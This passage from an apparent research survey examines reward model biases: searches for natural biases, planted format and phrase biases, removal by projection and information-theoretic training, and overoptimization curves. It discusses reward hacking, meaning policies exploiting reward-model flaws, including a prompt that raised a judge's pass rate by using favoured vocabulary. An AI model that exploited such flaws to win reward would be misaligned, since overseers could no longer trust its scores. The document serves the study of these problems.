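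The evidence for some of the ten attributes is also weaker than the count suggests. The test checked separately whether the reward model's score rose and whether the judge disliked the change. Each condition required a significant result from two of the three rewriters, but not necessarily the same two. When Claude Haiku 4.5 added encouragement to gather evidence, the score rose by 2.08, but the judge liked the change slightly more often than not. When Grok 4.1 Fast added it, the judge disliked the change, but the score didn't rise. Only GPT-5-mini's rewrites clearly met both conditions. The same is true of the attribute about mistakes that get people caught.

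The pairs are another weakness. To save money, the researchers usually compared a rewrite with the original answer and made no second rewrite. Using three rewriters guards against one model's quirks but not against habits they all share. Some of the originals were also bare refusals. In one printed example, "I can't help with that" became the same sentence followed by advice to consult a mental health professional. Such a pair may measure a preference for adding anything at all to a refusal.

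The case of invented facts is stronger. After the search found the unsourced quotations, the researchers wrote a broader attribute by hand, asking for specific false details about a made-up event. They told the rewriters not to change the answer's length or whether it refused. The false details added 2.52 points, and the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

### The same search on injected biases

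Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tested whether the search could detect three biases they had planted, which favored affirmative openings such as "Sure", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used a single reward model as both the reward model and the judge. For answers with the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a reward model's scores.

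The experiment covered only the first step of the search, in which the language model proposes candidates. The results are plotted as success rates, with ten attempts per condition and no overall count of biases recovered. For affirmative openings, the language model could name the right attribute even when the noise was far larger than the bonus. Success depended much more on how common the attribute was in the sampled answers than on the noise level. It was highest when many of the answers had the attribute and many didn't, and it fell when nearly all or nearly none had it.

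These results are a poor guide to how many natural biases the search would find. If the language model names affirmative openings even when the score barely depends on them, it is partly listing whatever differs visibly between answers. The natural candidates were also mostly rare. Eight of the 17 appeared in 2% or less of the sampled answers, and only two appeared in more than a fifth. The first step does badly on rare attributes, so many of the natural finds probably depended on later rounds, as the triple spaces did. The injected test didn't cover those rounds.

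The injected biases were also simpler because their bonus was the same for every prompt and the noise was unrelated to the attribute. When a natural bias is correlated with other features, the search can find one of those features instead, much as it found quotations before anyone tested for invented details in general. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases in Skywork-V2-8B. That is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to biases that are rare or confined to a few topics. They also can't tell whether the other 13 topics have no such biases or the search failed there. Kocher and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for the 52 invented biases in a policy, because the biases they found depended on the texts they used for the search.

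### Five features compared with human preference

An AI judge may share the reward model's preferences, and the search would then miss those biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge the answers. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. They tested four open reward models trained on the same preference data. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them twice, following Reber and colleagues' method. Paid annotators judged the pairs for most features, but three of the researchers voted on the vagueness pairs because those prompts were questions about language technology research.

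The reward models and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of the pairs on average, ranging from 12.6% for structure to over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The next table shows how often each side chose the version with more of the feature. The last two columns show the changes, in percentage points, after the researchers retrained the reward models to resist that feature.

| Feature | Reward models choose it | People choose it | Change in reward models' rate | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
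|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | less often than people | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

For jargon, the two rates alone don't show how well the reward models matched people on individual pairs. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer less than half the time, but still more often than people, who chose it only a fifth of the time. If the two sets of choices were independent, these rates would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs. The reward models and people actually disagreed on over 50%, so the models' choices didn't help predict which jargon-heavy answers people would like.

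Annotators slightly favored jargon in the training data (54.4%), but people chose it in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. Part of the gap may come from the rewriting, which produced heavy phrases such as "hemodynamic homeostasis". The gap is also consistent with entanglement, where jargon appeared in training answers that were better for other reasons. Across all five features, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices.

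The human votes are a firmer standard for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 100% when all three annotators agree and 67% when two do. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on that scale. The annotators averaged 85.7% for vagueness but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, although they could also vote for a tie, which may have lowered these figures. Many people seem to have had no settled view on whether the longer version was better, so disagreement between the reward models and a narrow majority means less for length.

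Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. The search of Skywork-V2-8B used a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as its judge. If that model also favors sycophantic answers, the search would have discarded sycophancy as a candidate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models using counterfactual data augmentation. For each feature, they took between 500 and 1,000 training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They kept the same winner, so the reward model learned not to prefer a worse answer because it had the feature. The average gap between the reward models' rate and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench,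 a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

The gains came mainly from jargon and vagueness, the only features for which the interval for disagreement excludes zero. The augmentation in effect plants a bias against a feature, without distinguishing good uses from bad ones. The reward models already agreed with people about structure, so training them against it pushed them away from the human rate. Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, with a loss of about 0.9% on RewardBench. The length rate fell to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%.

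### Preferences that depend on the prompt

The clearest evidence that natural biases depend on the prompt comes from Skywork-V2-8B. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that turning an answer into a list added 0.02 points to its score on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, which is indistinguishable from zero, but 2.30 points on 64 how-to prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.30-point gap means a 91% chance that the list is preferred. Bold type added 0.39 points on the broad prompts and 1.04 on the how-to prompts.

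This doesn't prove that the bias depends on the prompt, because a list may be a better way to set out instructions. The researchers report no judge's opinion on these pairs. Triple spaces are a better test, since it is hard to think of a question they help answer. The researchers measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 pairs for each, and the table shows nine of them.

| Topic | Points added by triple spaces |
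|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2.37 |
| AI consciousness | 2.31 |
| Politics | 1.39 |
| Medical advice | 1.09 |
| How-to guides | 0.25 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The effect of spacing is clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. Averaged over all 20, it is 0.07 points. An auditor who used an equal mixture of these topics would conclude that spacing doesn't affect Skywork-V2-8B's scores, when it affects them considerably, in a direction that depends on the topic. The 52 invented biases planted in the experiments so far apply in some settings and not in others, but none changes from a reward to a penalty when the topic changes.

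One possible cause is that the clues to a good answer differ between kinds of prompt. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for such clues in the labels of RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. The strongest were apologetic refusals in the safety questions, headers in the factual questions and a teacherly opening in the mathematics questions. These labels come from a benchmark, not training data, but a reward model trained on similar labels could learn to favour different features on different prompts. The value of length also seems to depend on the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

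Every figure from a paired test depends on the choice of prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested sycophancy only on prompts that state an opinion, and vagueness only on technical questions, because they expected each to matter there. Their rates therefore don't describe how the reward models behave in general.

### From a score gap to a trained policy

A paired test changes only one attribute, whereas optimization compares whole answers. Optimization can therefore make lists more common even if the reward model doesn't reward lists themselves, as may have happened under Zhang and colleagues' baseline reward model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy give an alternative definition of bias that would capture this effect. It subtracts the average score of a policy's own answers without the attribute from the average score of those with it. They didn't use it because some attributes are too rare to sample.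 Reber and colleagues warn against this simple comparison. It is a bad measure of what a reward model responds to, but it may be a better guide to what best-of-N will select. The two measures disagreed in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which found that four released reward models tended to give answers lower scores for containing a keyword in paired tests, but still gave the biased answers higher average scores during best-of-N sampling.

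The two measures should roughly agree for a planted bonus on an irrelevant feature, because answers with that feature don't tend to have better content. They can differ for a natural bias involving a feature that is correlated with quality.

A policy also has to produce an attribute before training can reinforce it. None of the sampled answers that the researchers checked contained triple spaces, so a policy might never produce them and be rewarded for it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge this and add that it is hard to predict which biases will emerge during optimization.

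Other preferences can't affect some kinds of training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only a demographic detail in the prompt. A Skywork reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described the user as white or male. A constant bonus for certain users cancels out in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave a bonus to answers written for the version of the prompt it was scoring. GRPO doesn't cancel this second bonus, which rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to the user's race or sex.

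## Attempts to remove natural and planted biases

A paired test can show that a reward model favours a feature, but not whether that preference is separate from the model's judgement of quality. Removing the preference gives some evidence of whether it is. If a preference for long answers has its own direction in the reward model's internal activations, a researcher can delete that direction and leave the rest of the scoring intact. If the preference is entangled with quality, deleting it will make the rest of the scoring worse. We therefore have to check how much the rest of the scoring suffers, as well as whether the bias goes away.

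### Deleting a direction

Before a reward model gives a score, it turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. In most reward models the last step is a weighted sum of these numbers, r = w·h + b, with fixed weights w. Fein and colleagues look for a bias in h with a difference-of-means probe. They average the hidden states of answers with an attribute, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to length one:

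p = (mean h with the attribute − mean h without it) / (length of this difference)

Null-space projection then removes the part of each hidden state that points along p:

h_new = h − α (p·h) p

At α = 1 nothing remains along p, while a smaller α removes only part of it.

Suppose h has two numbers, one for correctness and one for wordiness, and the score is their sum. A concise right answer at (3, 1) scores 4, a wordy right answer at (3, 5) scores 8, and a wordy wrong answer at (1, 5) scores 6, so the wordy wrong answer outscores the concise right one. The two right answers differ by (0, 4), which makes p = (0, 1), and projection sets wordiness to zero. The scores become 3, 3 and 1, so both right answers now outscore the wrong one.

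Now suppose the reward model also represents wordy answers as more correct, and places the wordy right answer at (6, 5). The difference is then (3, 4) and p = (0.6, 0.8). Projection still gives the two right answers equal scores, but it also removes some of the correctness. Two equally wordy answers whose correctness differs by 2 had scores 2 points apart before the projection, but only 0.32 apart afterwards.

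In both cases the two right answers ended up level, as they had to. When the score is a weighted sum, full projection always equalizes the average scores of the two groups that defined the probe, because the difference between the groups' averages lies entirely along p. Any bias will therefore seem to disappear on those examples. A real test has to use new answers and check the rest of the scoring, as Fein and colleagues did.

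### Length, hedging and position

The experiments tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-V2 series and share a training pipeline but start from different base models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, also starts from Llama. The fifth is an older, much weaker model based on DeBERTa.

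For length bias, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a solution can grow longer without becoming wrong. A Llama model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong solution per problem. The same model then padded the right solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, while the wrong ones averaged 184. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one, before and after projection.

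| Reward model | Concise right solution | Wordy right solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar preference for long answers. Its 83.7% accuracy came from that preference rather than from mathematical ability, since it performed at chance when lengths were similar and again after the projection. The four newer models instead penalize verbosity. Padding lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points, and projection cut the loss to about 6 points without changing its accuracy on concise solutions. On these problems, the length direction seems to have contained little else that mattered to the newer models' accuracy.

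On RewardBench 2, which covers a broader range of tasks, the newer models' scores correlate positively with length, at between 0.27 and 0.47. The projection raised these correlations slightly, from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues expected this, because the probe corrects a penalty on length. But a model that gives lower scores to long solutions in mathematics and higher scores to longer answers elsewhere doesn't have a single length bias of fixed size. The longer answers on RewardBench 2 may also simply be better. For open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new length probe instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

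The hedging test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to multiple-choice questions from four datasets. When only the right answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6, depending on the model.

Before the projection, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged version of a right answer on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, 99.7% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% on questions it ranked wrongly. Afterwards, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The nearly uniform penalty on hedging had hidden a useful signal, the model's greater preference for hedged answers on questions it ranked wrongly. However, an unhedged right answer is usually better than a hedged one, and the model now chose it only about two thirds of the time even on questions it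 ranked correctly.

Stated confidence gave a more mixed result. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured how strongly the reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with ranking the right answer first. Fully projecting out the confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength projection left it unchanged. Full projection improved one model and damaged the other even though they share a training pipeline, so entanglement here seems to depend on the individual reward model as well as on the type of bias.

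Position bias proved harder to remove than hedging. Fein and colleagues put the correct option in each position from A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. They report deviations of 2% to 28%, although their detailed results include one of 0.8. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models favoured the first. On the mathematics questions, projection cut DeBERTa's deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points and the AllenAI model's from 10.8 to 7.9, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at about 7.6. They still class position bias as a simple bias, which fits DeBERTa much better than the other models.

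Together, the length, position and hedging corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of more than five points, but that is a wide margin, since five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of score differences. In one Skywork model, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2 after the hedging projection. Fein and colleagues interpret narrower gaps as a sign that spurious credit has been removed. Some of the change may also be a loss of scale, which would weaken the reward relative to a fixed KL penalty.

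### Agreement with the user

To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a line to each question, in which the user suggested an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model ranked correctly without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it from 24% of the time (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% of the time (DeBERTa). The AllenAI model, one of the strongest of the five, favored it 58% of the time.

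They then tried to project out agreement. The next table gives the results on BigBench, a varied collection of language tasks. The middle column covers questions the reward model could answer but the user got wrong, and the last column covers questions the reward model got wrong but the user got right.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
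| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Every model became less likely to follow wrong suggestions but also lost some of the benefit of correct ones. The AllenAI model lost most of that benefit and became only slightly less likely to follow wrong suggestions. But on the mathematics questions, it followed them 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%.

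Much of this result comes from how the researchers built the probe. They compared replies that agree with the user's suggestion with replies that don't, whether or not the suggestion was right. The resulting direction represents agreement in general, so deleting it removes credit for agreeing with correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

Part of the trade-off would probably arise in any reward model. When a model can't rank the answers to a question correctly, it can benefit from the user's suggestion only by deferring to it, and the same deference misleads it when the user is wrong. A model that stopped deferring would lose the benefit shown in the last column, however it represented agreement internally. The table therefore doesn't prove that the two kinds of agreement share a direction. A better test would be whether the projection also hurts agreement on questions where both the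 user and the reward model are right.

Work on chat models gives some reason to think the two kinds can be told apart. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement at successive layers of a language model. They were hard to distinguish in the early layers, but by layer 25 they were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.07 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). Sycophantic praise had a separate direction throughout. The two agreement directions partly converged again from layer 30 onwards. Fein and colleagues took their probes from the final layer, so they could have missed a clearer separation in earlier layers.

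*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also found distinct internal patterns for the two kinds of agreement, then tried to suppress sycophancy by steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction. Sycophantic agreement fell steeply, while agreement with correct statements of hard fact stayed above 70%. The steering direction overlapped almost equally with both patterns, so an intervention can be fairly selective without aligning with only one. But separate patterns don't guarantee that an intervention will affect only one kind of agreement. Neither study tested reward models, whose training might merge the two kinds.

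### Familiar style and self-preference

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and measured how predictable each one was to ten language models. For a language model m, the measure is

s_m = (log-probability of the answer under m) / (number of bytes in the answer)

Some answers are predictable to every model, so the researchers subtracted the median of this value over the other nine models. A positive difference means the answer is unusually typical of m. They then correlated this difference with the reward.

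The average size of the correlations was about 0.1 for each reward model, and the largest was 0.37. Squaring them shows roughly how much of the variation in a reward model's ranking of answers they account for, which is about 1% for a typical correlation and 14% for the largest.

This sensitivity isn't simply a preference for the reward model's own base model. All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which none of them started from, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's correlation with its own base model was slightly negative. The correlations also come from ordinary answers rather than counterfactual pairs, so answers typical of Qwen2.5 may have scored well because they were better.

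*RewardBench 2* (2025) deals better with differences in quality by having reward models from several base families rank the same answers and comparing where each family's answers placed. If Qwen's answers were just better, every reward model should rank them higher. Instead, reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its family slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also ranked Tulu models' answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did. The effect is small but statistically significant.

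Most research on self-preference concerns language models that act as judges, and it has the same difficulty separating bias from quality. A strong model that often prefers its own answers may be right to do so. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used stand-ins of matched capability to estimate how much apparent self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. Correcting for this uncertainty removed 98.76% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, seven of 11 models still had a statistically significant preference, and the Qwen2.5 models showed one consistently.

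Familiarity may explain some of the remaining bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own text beyond a general preference for model-written text. It cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which, when quality was equal, eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. Results for model families are more consistent. In one cited experiment, judges who never saw their own answers still favoured answers from other models in their family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

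Removing self-preference has the same kind of side effect as removing agreement. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) added steering vectors to a judge's activations, and three of the four vectors reversed 97% of its unjustified votes for itself. Describing the bias in the judge's prompt reversed none, and fine-tuning with DPO reversed 49%. But the vectors also reversed many of the judge's justified votes for itself. The study concludes that self-preference is either non-linear or involves several directions. Alternatively, one direction may represent "my answer is better" whether or not that is true, much as the agreement probe doesn't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

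### One direction or many

A bias can thus be hard to remove for two reasons. It may share a direction with something useful, which is called entanglement, or it may be spread over so many directions that deleting one leaves most of it in place. Fein and colleagues used iterative null-space projection to try to find out how many directions each bias occupies. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of answers by their hidden states, deleted the direction the classifier had used, and trained a second classifier on what was left. The table gives the range of results across the five reward models. Each figure is the chance that a classifier ranks a random answer from one group above a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

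| Bias | First classifier | After deleting one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement (with wrong or with right suggestions) | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Hedging fits the single-direction idea very well. Length mostly does too, except in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the second classifier still reached 0.77. Position fits nearly as well, so it is odd that projection did so little to reduce position bias in the scores. Evidently, a feature can be easy to delete from the hidden state and still affect the score. This may be because the order of the options affects how well the model works out the answer in earlier layers.

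The first classifier for agreement was already close to chance in most models. Fein and colleagues offer two explanations. Both kinds of agreement may share a common direction, or the bias may run through several pathways. Only the second would mean that sycophancy is spread over many features. The results fit the first at least as well, and in that case sycophancy is entangled but not necessarily spread out.

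The evidence on style is weaker than the researchers' classification suggests. Linear classifiers detected style only moderately well, but deleting one direction lowered the second classifier's score to between 0.53 and 0.62, no higher than the scores for length. The researchers didn't rescore the answers after deleting the style direction, so they haven't tested whether style sensitivity resists projection. They argue, plausibly, that a global correction can't work because style is tied to content and varies with the prompt, but these figures don't establish that.

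### Removing planted formats

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a planted bias toward bold type and lists. They planted it using Zhang and colleagues' method, with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs.

Their method, called DIR, corrects the reward model during training. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. A small classifier looks at the difference between two answers' hidden states and tries to tell which answer has the format. The reward model then learns to predict people's choices while giving that classifier as little as possible to go on, by minimizing

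total loss = preference loss + λ × (estimated information about the format)

Training alternates between the reward model and the classifier, so the classifier keeps adapting as the reward model changes. Unlike a projection, this can in principle remove non-linear traces of a format, but it requires a label for each bias and a full training run.

The next table shows the results. Format decoupling is Zhang and colleagues' own correction. The last column is the simple average of the four RewardBench subsets that Li and colleagues report.

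| Training method | Bold win rate | List win rate | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Standard, after filtering the data | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Format decoupling | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

All three corrections bring the win rates close to 50%, but filtering lowers accuracy on every subset, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Removing only the planted pairs would be unlikely to cause this drop, because they make up about 2% of the data and the two answers in each pair have the same words, so they contain no information about quality. The filter probably also removed ordinary answers with bold type or lists, and with them many useful comparisons. The drop would then come from natural formatting and its connection to quality, not from the planted bias.

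The baseline is also uncertain. The standard model's win rates of 89.0% and 92.5% are identical to those Zhang and colleagues reported for a reward model trained on unmodified data. When they planted this same mixture, they got 83% and 80%. The match may be a coincidence, but if the standard model's figures come from the unmodified data, the table compares the corrected models with a naturally biased one and doesn't show how much of a planted bias DIR removed.

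Li and colleagues also used DIR on a natural length bias. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, though this was the lowest of all the methods they compared. This result isn't directly comparable to the near-total removal of the format bias, because a win rate on identical text should be 50%, but nobody knows what the correlation with length should be when longer answers are sometimes better. The source of this length bias is also unclear. In the training data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707, including the prompt), so the bias can't simply be a copy of that average.

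Another experiment addressed two biases at once, the natural length bias and a planted one. The phrase "Yes, you are right" was added to the start of one answer in 40% of the training pairs, and in 70% of those pairs it went on the preferred answer. The test for the planted bias added the phrase to rejected answers and checked whether the reward model still scored the better answer higher.

| Bias corrected in training | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy when the rejected answer has the phrase |
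|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 82.6% |
| Length only | 0.42 | not given |
| Phrase only | not given | 88.6% |
| Both | 0.44 | 84.4% |

Correcting both biases together worked better than correcting neither, but it reduced each bias less than correcting that bias alone. Accuracy against the phrase rose by 1.8 points with the joint correction, compared with 6.0 when only the phrase was corrected. The difference was smaller when 80% of the pairs contained the phrase, with gains of 5.4 and 6.5 points. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off and note that the joint correction also had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench. Still, the corrections interfered with each other even though the researchers had no reason to expect a four-word opening to be closely tied to length. Natural biases that regularly occur together could interfere more, but this experiment doesn't test that.

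### Natural biases that a simple edit reduces

How hard a bias is to remove doesn't reliably show whether it is natural or planted. Hedging, a natural bias, comes close to having a single direction, as does length in most of the models that Fein and colleagues tested. A planted bias may also not be simple, since a reward model can learn planted pairs in ways that overlap with what it has already learned about good formatting. None of these studies used the same probe on a natural and a planted version of one bias, which would be the most direct comparison.

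*BiasReducer* adds to the evidence that natural biases can yield to simple methods. It leaves the hidden states alone and changes only the weights w in the final sum:

w_new = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

C is the direction in which the hidden state tends to move when an attribute such as length or confidence increases. If C points the same way as p and λ equals α, this edit produces the same scores as null-space projection. The method differs from null-space projection in how it finds the direction, how strongly it edits, and which attributes it chooses. For each new dataset, it ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores, without using preference labels.

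Across five reward models, the best combination of edits raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. A single edit produced most of the gain (6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points). An AI judge also rated policies trained on one of the edited reward models as less sycophantic. This is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy resists linear correction, but that reward model had several edits, so the improvement may not have come from deleting a sycophancy direction.

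Other results from the same study suggest that these biases are less self-contained than a planted bonus. The most useful edits varied across datasets and reward models. A fixed edit, chosen because it worked best on the original data, did slightly better than dataset-specific selection on one benchmark, but on another it gained only 1.0 point, while dataset-specific selection gained 6.0.

The choice of direction mattered even more. To find the attributes, the method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into a small number of active components. Editing along the component for an attribute raised accuracy by only about half a point, while the large gains came from editing along C, which includes whatever tends to accompany the attribute. The isolated components may just have been poor estimates, but we would also expect this difference if much of a natural bias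 works through features that occur alongside the named attribute.

C would then also pick up quality whenever it tends to accompany the attribute. The method limits this risk by capping the loss of accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. The benchmarks mostly can't detect such a loss, because at least two of them concentrate on cases where an attractive style conflicts with the better answer. A reward model that undervalued useful detail could score well on those cases and still make worse choices on prompts where the longer answer is better.

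## What happens when a policy is optimized against each kind

A correction can barely change a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons and still change which answers a policy learns to write. Researchers have to run the optimization and judge the resulting answers to see that change. For a natural bias, the true reward is unknown, so they need a substitute for it to judge the answers.

### A known truth with errors nobody planted

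Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project to train models on human feedback. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

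Two simple curves fitted the gold scores of the optimized policies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

best-of-N: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

The starting policy has a gold score of zero. In the best-of-N curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles the best gold score that best-of-N can reach and moves the peak to four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

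In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N gold score peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. By 60,000 samples it has fallen only to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it up to 60,000. The curve still fit, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the benefit of size came through β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues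 warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also considered whether the proxy's errors might be simple random noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of each proxy gain that is real is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. In the experiments it did fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or the errors had some structure that optimization could find.

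This puts the experiment between natural and planted biases. The true reward is known by construction, as with a planted bias, but nobody chose the proxies' errors, which came from limited data, limited capacity and the way reward models generalize.

However, the experiment leaves out an important source of natural bias. The gold model was trained on human comparisons and has probably picked up annotators' biases, which the experiment treats as part of the truth. If the gold model scores long answers higher, a proxy that learns to do the same counts as correct, and a policy that grows wordier counts as improving. The curves therefore measure only errors in copying the gold model.

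### What later work changed

Later experiments suggest that the true reward does not always rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among sampled answers. Depending on the conditions, the true reward could improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. A policy can also exploit a bias without any visible decline in quality, as in a case Wahi gives from a production system. After a revised prompt used the vocabulary a judge favoured, the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at finding defects stayed the same.

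Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) on whether tests on fixed data can predict the outcome of optimization. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each, using the other reward models in turn as the gold standard. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well the policies did, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a reward model but can't replace running the optimization.

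A natural length bias can also look small on the audit distribution and large on the policy-induced one. Park and colleagues (2024), as Lamparth and colleagues report, found that the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy correlated only weakly with length on preference data like its training data, but substantially on answers the policy wrote itself. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implied reward in 11 of 12 penalized settings. By contrast, a fixed bonus for a planted phrase adds the same amount to an answer's reward on both distributions, and only the number of answers that receive it changes.

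### Two studies of ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in a setting like that of Gao and colleagues in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

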